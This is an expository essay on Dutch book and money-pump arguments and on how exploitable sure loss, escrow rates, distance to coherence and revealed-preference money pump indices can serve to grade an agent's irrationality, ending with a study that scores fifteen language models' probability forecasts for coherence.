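# Is exploitable loss the right measure of an agent's irrationality?

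## How an agent can be made to lose for certain

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person or a firm. The theory represents beliefs as credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants as preferences between options. In this theory, credences should obey the axioms of probability, and preferences should obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Those that do are called coherent.

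Two famous arguments for these standards appeal to a sure loss of money. In a Dutch book, an adversary offers an agent with incoherent credences a set of bets that are each acceptable by those credences but together lose money whatever happens. In a money pump, an adversary leads an agent with circular preferences through a series of trades that are each acceptable by those preferences but end in a sure loss. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the possibility of such a loss proves the agent irrational. Some of them, along with some statisticians and economists, have gone further and measured an agent's irrationality by how much an adversary could take for certain.

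### Betting against incoherent credences

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker sells two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Hájek states the usual assumption that if a ticket pays S when a claim is true, an agent with credence p in the claim values the ticket at p times S and will buy or sell it at that price. So the agent pays 60 cents for each ticket, or $1.20 for both. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent collects $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

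The bookmaker can do this without any view about the weather. The agent also loses if its credences add up to less than 1. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, it would sell both tickets for a total of 80 cents and then have to pay out $1.

The rules at issue are the three basic axioms of probability. No credence may fall below 0. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", must get credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. The rain agent cannot satisfy both of the last two axioms, because its credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2.

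According to the Dutch book theorem, breaking any of the three probability axioms is enough for a sure loss. An agent with a negative credence would pay someone to take away a ticket that can never cost its holder anything. An agent with credence 0.95 in a tautology would sell, for 95 cents, a ticket that is certain to pay $1. For the addition rule, Skyrms, in *Coherence*, imagines a bookmaker who trades three contracts. Each pays a pound of gold, the first if the horse Stewball wins, the second if Molly wins, and the third if either wins. The bookmaker values the first two at one ounce each and the third at four ounces. A customer buys the first two for a total of two ounces, sells the bookmaker the third for four, and is two ounces richer before the race starts, then repeats the trades.

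The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that a cunning bettor could arrange bets so that anyone who broke the laws of probability would lose whatever happened. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached the result independently a few years later and made it a foundation of his theory of probability. De Finetti's agent is a bookmaker that must post prices and take bets in either direction at those prices, so it cannot protect itself by choosing a side.

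The fact that incoherent agents can be made to lose for certain supports coherence only if coherent agents cannot. Hájek illustrates this with mortality. People who break some rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to keep the rule, because people who keep it will die too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse theorem for coherent agents in 1955. If an agent's betting prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. This is because each bet at those prices has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists.

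The converse theorem needs either a stronger axiom about tautologies or a narrower definition of a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example that nothing is both red and green all over. This claim is a necessary truth but not a tautology, so an agent could doubt it without breaking the axioms as stated above, even though a bet against it would lose in every possible situation.

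### Trading against cyclic preferences

Dutch books test only an agent's credences and, as the online essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out, don't constrain its preferences. An agent might have faultless credences about the weather and still rank its options in an order that makes no sense.

Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A. An adversary offers C in exchange for A and a penny, and the agent agrees because it prefers C to A by enough to pay a penny. The adversary then offers B for C and a penny, and after that A for B and a penny. The agent agrees both times. It now owns A again and is three pennies poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the adversary can repeat the trades.

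The earliest version of this story is in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration. Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. One step up in rank is worth more to him than $500, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But $1,000 is worth more to him than two steps in rank, so he prefers assistant to full. The department head notices this and starts charging him for each change of post. The example is good because Mr. S.'s preferences form a cycle even though each of his comparisons is sensible taken alone.

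Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, one of the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows. Transitivity means that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Continuity means that, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third option into two options does not change the agent's preference between them.

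The last two, continuity and independence, are easier to understand through violations. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates a violation of continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who would not accept even a tiny risk of death for a chance at the second bar. Its example for independence is someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option.

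An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it assigned every outcome a number, called a utility, and ranked its options by their probability-weighted average utility. The simple pump fails against it because every swap it accepts raises that average, so no series of swaps can take it from A to A minus three pennies, which has a lower average. *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supplies the further step needed for trades in gambles. When an agent that satisfies independence swaps one lottery for another it prefers, at least one possible result of the draw leaves it better off than if it had kept the first, so no adversary can bring it back to where it started at a certain loss.

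These results hold in the standard settings, where the number of offers is finite. An endless series is trickier, because accepting can look right at every step and still lead to a loss. For example, each trade might bring the agent a bit more money, but an agent who accepts every offer must hand everything back and pay a fee. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends expected utility maximisers even in such cases, provided that they look ahead before they accept the first offer.

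Looking ahead helps the cyclic agent as well. Gustafsson grants that the textbook money pump is not very convincing, because an agent who knew the full list of offers in advance would stop trading partway round. He then constructs other sequences of offers that exploit agents even if they look ahead, and argues from them that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, in which the adversary collects a fixed payment but keeps a tiny risk of having to give something up in return. So even on a committed defender's account, violating one of the four axioms does not lead to a strictly sure loss, and a measure based on sure loss would not cover all incoherence.

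### Symptom, harm and measure

An agent is exploitable if some set of offers would make it lose for certain, but it is actually exploited only if someone makes those offers and it accepts them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an incoherent agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to take advantage. It might even profit. If the bookmaker in the rain example bought the two tickets from the agent at 60 cents each, the agent would take in $1.20, pay out $1 and gain 20 cents whether or not it rained. Hájek observes that a bumbling or kindly bookmaker could also sell the agent the losing combination by accident.

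In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) separates two steps in the argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, one from the cycle to exploitation and one from exploitation to irrationality, and notes that critics have disputed both. People often take the second step without pausing, but it can mean any of three quite different claims.

One is that exploitability is a symptom of irrationality. This was probably Ramsey's view. He thought that the choices of someone with incoherent beliefs would depend on how one happened to describe the options, and that this was the absurdity. Skyrms accordingly calls the cunning bettor a dramatic device, and the Dutch book a "striking symptom of a deeper incoherence". The rain agent shows what they have in mind. Value the rain ticket first and subtract the price afterwards: the ticket is worth 0.6 × $1, or 60 cents, so at a price of 60 cents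 the agent breaks even. Now describe the same purchase by its net results, a gain of 40 cents if it rains and a loss of 60 cents if it does not. Weighted by the agent's credences, that comes to 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60, or minus 12 cents. With coherent credences of 0.6 and 0.4 the two sums agree. (The Dutch book works only on an agent that does the sum the first way, so the fault and the loss can already come apart.)

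The founding text on money pumps gives some support to the same reading. Davidson and colleagues introduce the greedy department head only after making their main complaint, that Mr. S. has no rational choice because whichever post he picks, he prefers another.

A different claim is that exploitability harms the agent, which therefore has a practical reason to get rid of it. People often present the arguments to beginners this way, but this version is much weaker. Hájek compares the mere possibility of meeting a hostile bookmaker to that of dying painfully in Venice. You can rule out dying in Venice by never going there, but whether you should stay away depends on how likely the death is and what else you would miss. He also points out that a sure loss is not the worst kind, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia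 of Philosophy judges the harm version of the Dutch book argument to be far from cogent. It is more favourable to the symptom version, but only given idealised assumptions about how an agent's credences affect its evaluation of bets.

The remaining claim, that the size of the sure loss measures how irrational the agent is, does not follow from either of the others. A harm could be real and still bear no fixed relation to the fault that caused it, just as pneumonia causes coughing but doctors don't judge its severity by how loud the cough is. To defend the measure, one has to show that agents with larger losses are more irrational than agents with smaller ones, and that the ranking depends more on the agents themselves than on the bets and opponents they happen to face. One could hold this while denying that exploitability harms anyone, since the size of a possible loss can be informative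 even if nobody ever collects the money.

### Why anyone wanted a matter of degree

Everyone is incoherent, because coherence requires credence 1 in every tautology, including those too long for anyone to read. Under versions that extend this rule to all necessary truths, a person who is a little unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem because they have never heard that it was proved is incoherent too. Hájek says that the ideal is for logically omniscient agents, not humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that for most agents, trying to root out every such inconsistency would be hopeless and counterproductive.

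A test that everyone fails is of little use for comparing people. It puts someone who is slightly less than certain of an obscure theorem in the same class as someone who is 90 per cent sure of rain and 90 per cent sure of no rain. It also doesn't show improvement, because an agent that removes half its inconsistencies is still incoherent.

The sure loss seems a natural remedy because it is already a number, but it has to be divided by some measure of the amount at stake. With $1 tickets, the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses 20 cents on the pair, one with 0.9 and 0.9 loses 80 cents, and one with 0.51 and 0.5 loses one cent. Most people would rank the three agents' irrationality in the same order. But if the tickets pay $100, the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 loses $20, even though its beliefs are the same.

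## How exploitable loss is calculated

A sure loss grows with the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on how well language models reason with probabilities, uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Those who want to measure the degree of irrationality can divide the loss by the size of the stakes, which can be defined in several ways.

### Putting the bets in escrow

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment, as if both sides had to put the most they could lose in escrow until the bet is settled. Dividing the sure loss by the amount in escrow gives a rate of incoherence, which stays the same if all the stakes double.

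The rate depends on whose escrow is the denominator. The rain agent could lose the 60 cents it pays for each of its two tickets, so its escrow is $1.20. Its sure loss of 20 cents is one sixth of that, which is its rate of loss. The adversary could lose 40 cents on each ticket, so its escrow is 80 cents, and its profit of 20 cents is a rate of one quarter.

The choice also affects which bets an adversary should offer. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) considers an agent with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If the adversary sells a $1 ticket on each, the agent pays $1.50 and gets $1 back. The adversary has put 40, 30 and 80 cents in escrow, so its rate of profit is 50/150, or one third. Leaving out the third ticket raises the rate to 3/7, because it lowers the sure profit by 20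 cents, to 30, and the escrow by 80 cents, to 70.

However, the third ticket raises the agent's rate of loss from 30/130 to 50/150, because the agent puts up only 20 cents for it and buying it adds 20 cents to the sure loss. So an adversary maximizing the agent's rate of loss sells all three tickets, while one maximizing their own rate of profit sells only two.

Neither rate distinguishes large mistakes from small ones when the mistake concerns a single logical truth. The agent with credence 0.95 in a tautology loses 5 cents on a $1 ticket, which is the most it could lose, so its rate of loss is 100 per cent. An agent with credence 0.9999 loses only a hundredth of a cent, but its rate of loss is also 100 per cent. The rate of profit doesn't separate the two agents either, because the adversary cannot lose anything in either case and so its escrow is zero.

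For such cases, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use a neutral escrow, which is the size of the stake, or the amount the ticket pays if it wins. The two agents then score 0.05 and 0.0001, which seems right. The paper is about uncertainty in mathematics and starts from a worry raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Such a person will be incoherent, and it would be good to know by how much. The paper also asks whether rounding a set of coherent probabilities to two decimal places is any worse than rounding them to ten.

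### The sum of the stakes or the largest stake

A Dutch book usually contains several bets, so calculating its total escrow requires a rule for combining the escrows of the individual bets. Seidenfeld and colleagues allow any rule that meets seven conditions. Four of them determine the range of possible totals: a single bet's total is its own escrow, a bet with no escrow adds nothing, the total never falls when one of the escrows rises, and the total never exceeds the sum of the escrows. The sum is therefore the highest total allowed. The lowest is the largest single escrow, because reducing all the others to zero cannot raise the total and leaves a total equal to the largest escrow.

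With the neutral escrow, the two extreme normalisations are division by the sum of the stakes and division by the largest stake. The first amounts to giving the adversary a fixed budget of stakes to spread over all its bets. The second caps each bet but lets the adversary place one on every claim about which the agent has a credence. The same rain agent now has four scores:

| The sure loss of 20 cents divided by | Divisor | Score |
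|---|---|---|
| The agent's escrow, added over the bets | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| The adversary's escrow, added over the bets | $0.80 | 0.25 |
| The sum of the stakes | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| The largest stake | $1.00 | 0.20 |

None of these measures is the true score, but the choice between them matters. Dividing by the sum and dividing by the largest stake can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, as the next section shows.

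### The best bets as a linear program

The most damaging bets are easy to see for the rain agent, but finding them for an agent with credences in fourteen overlapping claims requires a search. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, set up this search as a linear program. Computers routinely solve such problems, which involve maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

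Suppose that the agent has credences p₁, …, pₙ in n claims. List every possible world, meaning every way in which the claims could turn out true or false together. The adversary chooses a stake bᵢ on each claim, positive if it buys the ticket from the agent and negative if it sells the ticket. On claim i it earns bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the claim is true and −bᵢpᵢ if the claim is false. The problem is then:

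*Choose b₁, …, bₙ, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, so that the adversary's total profit in its worst possible world is as large as possible.*

To make this a linear program, one adds an unknown t, requires the adversary's profit in every world to be at least t, and maximises t. Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold removes the absolute values. The maximum t is the agent's sure loss per unit of total stake, and it is zero exactly when the agent is coherent. The number of worlds can grow very fast with the number of claims, which matters when the adversary's computing power is limited.

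The same number can also be described without betting, as the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The distance between two sets of credences here is the largest gap between them on any single claim.

First, the profit cannot exceed the distance. Any coherent credences c₁, …, cₙ come from some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. The adversary's profit in its worst world is at most its average profit under those probabilities, which is the sum of the terms bᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ). Since the absolute stakes add up to at most 1, this sum is at most the largest gap |cᵢ − pᵢ|. This holds for every coherent set of credences, including the nearest.

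A game between the adversary and an opponent shows that the adversary can earn the full distance. The adversary picks the stakes, and the opponent picks the probabilities of the worlds to keep the adversary's average profit low. If the adversary moves first, the opponent puts all the probability on the adversary's worst world, so the adversary gets its guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first and picks credences c, the adversary puts its whole stake on the claim with the largest gap and earns that gap. The opponent therefore picks the c that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and the adversary earns the distance. Because the average profit is linear in each player's choice and both sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex, the minimax theorem implies that the result is the same whoever moves first, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

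For the rain agent, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the agent's. Any other coherent pair differs from the agent's by more than 0.1 in at least one credence. A bookie does best by selling the agent half a ticket on rain and half a ticket on no rain. The agent pays 30 cents for each half and gets 50 cents back in total, whether or not it rains. It therefore loses 10 cents on a total stake of $1, a rate of 0.1, which equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

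Andrews and Sarkar work through a less obvious case from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return. The model gave probability 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, but the parts add up to 0.7833. The adversary buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the adversary keeps a third of the discrepancy, about 0.011. The closest consistent forecasts split the discrepancy equally, with each part raised by 0.011 and the whole lowered by 0.011.

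### Capping each bet instead

Almost the same proof works when each stake is capped at 1 and there is no limit on their sum. Only the adversary's best reply changes. Instead of putting its whole budget on the claim with the largest gap, it stakes 1 on every claim with a gap. It then earns the sum of the gaps, so the sure loss equals the smallest possible sum of gaps between the agent's credences and coherent ones. This result is from De Bona and Finger (2015), *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*.

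The rain agent scores 0.2 on this measure. Its nearest coherent credences are no longer unique, since 0.5 and 0.5 are a total of 0.2 away, and so are 0.6 and 0.4. Changing both credences equally and changing only one are therefore equally good repairs by this measure.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses a weighted version whose weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the score is the average gap rather than the total, so the rain agent's score returns to 0.1. Incoherence scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because their denominators can differ.

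These identities give some support to the idea that sure loss measures irrationality, because they show that the loss is a fact about how far an agent's credences are from obeying the probability axioms, as well as about the agent's dealings with a fictional bookmaker. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) uses this link to explain why ordinary thinkers should try to get closer to coherence even if they will never reach it. As the distance shrinks, so does the most that an adversary could take from them at standard stakes. But this explanation gives little reason to someone who doubts that a possible loss is bad in itself, because by the identity the distance and the loss are the same number. There are also many ways to measure distance, and the identities don't show which one measures irrationality.

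A graded measure also gives an incoherent agent a goal short of full coherence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in each of three outcomes, one of which must happen, and has to price a ticket that pays nothing, $1 or $2 depending on the outcome. Weighting the payouts by the credences gives 90 cents. Schervish and colleagues showed that any price from 90 cents to $1.10 leaves the adversary's best rate of profit unchanged at one ninth, and any price outside that range raises it. A coherent agent would have only one safe price. The incoherent agent can therefore still use its credence-weighted price without becoming more exploitable.

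### Beliefs that change

The bets so far all take place at one moment, but an agent can also lose through how it plans to change its credences. De Bona and Staffel describe an agent with credence 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.4 that B is true without A, and 0.2 that B is false. If it learns that B is true, it should have credence 0.5 in A, because the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, but it plans to have credence 0.4.

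The adversary sells the agent two tickets. One costs 40 cents and pays $1 if A and B are both true. The other costs 8 cents and pays 40 cents if B is false. If B turns out false, the agent gets 40 cents back and is 8 cents down. If B turns out true, the first ticket becomes a plain bet on A, and the adversary buys it back at the agent's new price of 40 cents, so the agent is again 8 cents down. The agent's starting credences were coherent, so the whole loss comes from the plan.

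In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) measure exploitable loss as a share of the agent's initial wealth. A coherent model's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Let D be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Under betting rules that limit the agent's liability, the largest share of its initial wealth that an adversary can take for certain is D/(1 + D). If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 today but expects to give it 0.5 on average tomorrow, D is 0.1 and the adversary can take one eleventh of its wealth. The maximum share is one half, when D is 1. Reason and colleagues mostly use a different measure because D is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates.

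### Reading inconsistency off purchases

For preferences, economists have mostly worked from records of what people bought and at what prices. They say a shopper reveals a preference for one bundle of goods over another by buying the first when the second cost no more. The preference is strict if the second cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of such preferences in which at least one is strict. The economist S. N. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced all of them.

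Like the probability axioms, this test is pass or fail. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index to measure the degree of failure. They designed it for supermarket records in which most households fail the test. Each purchase in a cycle contributes the cost of the bundle the shopper bought minus the cost, at the same prices, of the next bundle in the cycle. The index is the sum of these differences divided by what the shopper spent on the whole cycle.

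*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) illustrates the calculation with two goods. A shopper buys 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second when they cost $1 and $2 per unit, so the bundle (1,2) costs $5. Later the prices are $2 and $1, and the shopper buys (2,1), again for $5. Each time, the other bundle would have cost $4. The shopper has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which is a cycle.

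A trader who starts with one (1,2) bundle in stock can profit from this. In the first period the trader sells it to the shopper for $5 and buys (2,1) on the market for $4. In the second period the trader sells (2,1) to the shopper for $5 and buys (1,2) back for $4. The trader ends with the same stock and $2 more. The shopper spent $10, so the money pump index is 20 per cent.

This calculation doesn't need a trader either. If the shopper had bought the same two bundles in the opposite order, the bill would have been $8. The shopper bought more of the second good in the first period and more of the first good in the second period, each time buying more of the good that was then more expensive.

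Afriat had already proposed an efficiency index for the same purpose. The method shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and counts a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it would have fitted into the smaller budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the cycles disappear (strictly speaking, the upper limit of such fractions), so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the two-good example, the other bundle is strictly cheaper until the $5 budget shrinks to $4, so the index is 0.8. Both methods therefore give an inconsistency of 20 per cent.

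The money pump index and Afriat's index diverge when the links in a cycle are unequal, because the money pump index adds up all the links while Afriat's index depends only on the weakest. Suppose that in the first period the shopper had bought no units of the first good and 2.5 of the second, which also costs $5. At the later prices this bundle would have cost $2.50. The trader can now extract $1 in the first period and $2.50 in the second, so the money pump index rises to 35 per cent. Afriat's index stays at 0.8, because shrinking the budgets to that level still breaks the first link, and one broken link is enough to break the cycle.

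Echenique and colleagues push this to the limit with an example of three purchases, governed by a small number δ. Here it is with δ at 0.01:

| Purchase | Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the next bundle in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 and 1 cent | (0.0001, 0) | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 2 | 1 cent and $100 | about (0.0001, 0.0001) | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 3 | $1 and $1 | (1, 0) | $1 | 0.01 cents |

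The first two links are exact ties and add nothing to the pump, while the third adds almost a dollar. The shopper spent $1.02 in all, so the money pump index is 98 per cent. For general δ it is (1 − δ²)/(1 + 2δ), which approaches 100 per cent as δ shrinks. Yet Afriat's index is 1, the score of a fully consistent shopper, because shrinking the budgets by any amount puts the second bundle outside the first budget and the third outside the second, which breaks the cycle.

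The example is meant to count in favour of the money pump index, and it does show that Afriat's index can miss a great deal of money. The purchases imply that the shopper paid $1 for something no better than a bundle on sale for a hundredth of a cent. But I think the example also exposes a weakness in the money pump index, because that conclusion depends entirely on two exact ties. If one price were recorded slightly wrong, correcting it could make the cycle vanish, and the score of 98 per cent would have come from a misprint. Afriat's index measures how much error one must forgive, while the money pump index measures how much money is at stake, and it isn't clear that the amount of money at stake is a measure of how irrational the shopper is.

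### What the pump is worth to the consumer

The trader's profit behind the money pump index is easy to compute, but nothing so far explains why it should measure anything about the shopper. Sure loss had the same gap before the distance results. Lanier and colleagues fill this gap for a related quantity, the total money pump, which is the most money that could be saved by reassigning all the recorded bundles among the periods while keeping each period's prices fixed. In the two-good example, it is $2.

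The total pump provably always equals two other quantities, wasted money and lost utility. Wasted money is what the shopper spent minus the smallest amount that would have bought the same total utility. The shopper's utility function is assumed to stay the same from period to period, so that utilities can be added up. The calculation uses whichever utility function gives the least waste, which is the most favourable interpretation of the shopper's tastes. For lost utility, utility is measured in dollars, and the shopper is supposed to maximise utility minus spending. The loss is the total amount by which the purchases fell short of the best available, again under the most favourable utility function.

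An example utility function shows how the three agree. Let a bundle's utility be its cost at the first prices or at the second prices, whichever is lower. Then (1,2) and (2,1) are both worth $4, but the shopper paid $5 for each. Buying (2,1) at the first prices and (1,2) at the second would have cost $4 each time, exactly what the bundles are worth. Measured as utility minus price, each actual purchase was $1 worse than that, so the lost utility is $2. The shopper could also have had the same total utility for $8 instead of $10, so the wasted money is $2.

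The first half of the proof shows that the waste is at least as large as the total pump. A reassignment gives the shopper the same bundles, and therefore the same total utility under any utility function. Any money it saves must have been wasted. The second half shows that the two are equal under some utility function. Once the trader has made the best reassignment, no further pump is possible, because a further pump would yield a better one. An older theorem says that purchases with no pump fit some well-behaved utility function, and under that function the original shopper's waste equals the total pump.

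This is a better defence of the measure than any story about traders, because it holds even if no trader exists. But it assumes that tastes and the value of a dollar stay the same in every period. Lanier and colleagues give a case where this assumption fails. A shopper buys one unit each of two goods at $1 per unit, then two units of each at $2 per unit. A trader loses $2 in the first period and makes $4 in the second, for a profit of $2, or 20 per cent of the shopper's $10 spending. That is the same percentage as for the inconsistent shopper. Yet the goods might be ones people buy more of during a holiday, even though they cost more then.

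To deal with this, the paper also defines a constrained pump, in which the trader may not lose money in any round. The festive shopper then scores zero and the inconsistent shopper still scores $2. In general, the constrained pump is zero exactly when the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. A second theorem shows that it equals constrained versions of the same two quantities, in which the shopper may not spend more in any period than they actually did. The paper also connects the unconstrained version to Afriat's work. Treating all the purchases as a single purchase and dividing the wasted money by total spending gives a form of Afriat's measure of waste.

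No theorem of this kind exists for the index of Echenique and colleagues. One reason is that a household's purchases may contain several cycles, which they summarise by taking the mean or median. An average can rise when cycles are removed. Lanier and colleagues add a third purchase to the two-good example, (5/3, 5/3) at prices of $2 and $1. There are now four cycles, with pumps of $2, $1, $2 and $1, so the mean is $1.50. A slight change to the third bundle removes both $1 cycles, which should count as an improvement, but the mean rises to $2, and from 12.5 to 16.7 per cent as a share of spending. The constrained pump is $2 both before and after the change.

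Another group of economists proposed counting only the largest cycle. This avoids the averaging but can understate how much a trader could extract. In a second example with four purchases, the largest cycle yields $5, but a trader who skips it and uses two smaller cycles of $4 each makes $8.

Even the total pump is only a lower limit on what the shopper wasted, since it comes from the most favourable reading of their tastes. Suppose the shopper in the two-good example cares about almost nothing except the first good. The two purchases supplied three units of it, which would have cost $3 in the first period, so the shopper wasted nearly $7 of the $10. The total pump is still $2, because it depends only on prices and purchases. Two shoppers with the same score may have wasted very different amounts, and it is impossible to tell from their receipts alone which wasted more.

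## How the score depends on the bets offered

The score for an agent's credences depends on which claims the adversary can bet on, just as a shopper's score depends on which purchases are on record. The rain agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain, and no bet on rain alone can guarantee a loss. The adversary can guarantee the 20-cent loss only by also betting on no rain.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines coherence relative to a list of events. An agent's credences are coherent on that list if some probability distribution gives every event on it the same probability as the agent does. Suppose the list contains "rainy", "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy". The credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must then add up to the credence in "rainy". If "warm" and "warm or rainy" join the list, the credence in "warm or rainy" must also equal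 the credence in "warm" plus the credence in "rainy" minus the credence in "warm and rainy". An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second, so it can score zero on the short list and more than zero on the long one.

Adding claims to the list can never lower an agent's exploitable loss, because the adversary can bet nothing on the new claims and place the old bets again. Andrews and Sarkar point this out for the loss per unit of total stake, and the same reasoning works when the divisor is the largest stake. (It fails for averages. In Kato's equally weighted version, adding two claims on which the rain agent's credences were faultless would halve its score of 0.1.) So if one agent scores zero on three questions and another scores 0.01 on three hundred, we know very little about which is more coherent, because the first may just have had fewer chances to make a mistake.

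### How the ranking can flip

Giving both agents the same list removes that problem, but the ranking can still depend on the divisor. Suppose two agents state credences about whether it will rain tomorrow in each of ten cities, and rain in one city has no logical bearing on rain in another. One agent makes a single large error, with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain for Paris, and 0.5 in each for the other nine cities. The other makes ten small errors, with credence 0.52 in rain and 0.52 in no rain for every city.

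| | One large error | Ten small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss on $1 tickets | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Tickets the adversary uses | 2 | 20 |
| Loss divided by the sum of the stakes | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Loss divided by the largest stake | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The agent with one large error is five times as incoherent as the other agent under the first divisor, but half as incoherent under the second.

The philosopher Julia Staffel, De Bona's co-author on updating, argues for dividing by the largest stake. She objects that dividing by the sum of the stakes lets the worst Dutch book alone determine the score. When an adversary combines two books, both the losses and the stakes add up, so the combined rate lies between the two separate rates. The adversary therefore gains nothing by adding a book with a lower or equal rate. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 for both Paris and Rome scores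 0.1, the same as an agent with that error for Paris alone. Staffel also considers an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in a claim and its opposite, and 0.9 in a tautology. The tautology alone yields a rate of 0.1, so the agent could fully correct the other two credences without changing its score.

This matters because Staffel wants the measure to reflect overall progress towards coherence. Suppose the agent with one large error reconsiders and ends up with credences of 0.59 and 0.59 for all ten cities. Its score improves from 0.1 to 0.09 if we divide by the sum of the stakes, but worsens from 0.2 to 1.8 if we divide by the largest stake. The second result is surely closer to the truth.

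Using the largest stake, however, penalises agents for having many opinions. An agent with credences of 0.501 and 0.501 on a thousand unrelated pairs loses only a fifth of a cent on each, but $2 in all, ten times the loss of the agent that is badly wrong about Paris. Repetition also raises the score. Hess and Levine allow the same event to appear on a list more than once, as it would if someone asked about it in two different wordings. If the Paris agent gave the same answers both times, its score would double from 0.2 to 0.4, though nobody had found a second mistake. If we divided by the sum of the stakes instead, the score would stay at 0.1. Staffel's choice seems right for following one agent's progress on a fixed list of claims. Comparing agents with different numbers of opinions would first require a rule for counting opinions, and it is hard to see what would make one such rule correct.

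### Fifteen models and one list of events

Andrews and Sarkar fixed these choices in advance. They asked fifteen language models the same questions and divided each model's sure loss by the sum of the stakes.

Andrews and Sarkar asked questions about share prices on 100 stock-days, with two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, a model was given the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by how much they usually varied, but not the company's name. The next day's scaled return could fall into one of four ranges. The model gave a probability for each of the fourteen events these ranges can form, counting every combination except none and all of them. Each question went to a fresh session with no access to the other answers.

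The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average sure loss of 0.0021 per unit staked. This loss is small but too large to come from rounding alone, since rounding to four decimal places, as the instructions asked, could produce a loss of at most 0.00005. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. Because this loss equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, making GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent would require moving some of them by about a fifth of a percentage point on average, compared with 20 percentage points for Mistral Small.

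The fifteen models differed little in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in sure loss but only 32 in accuracy. Even so, ranking the models by sure loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orders.

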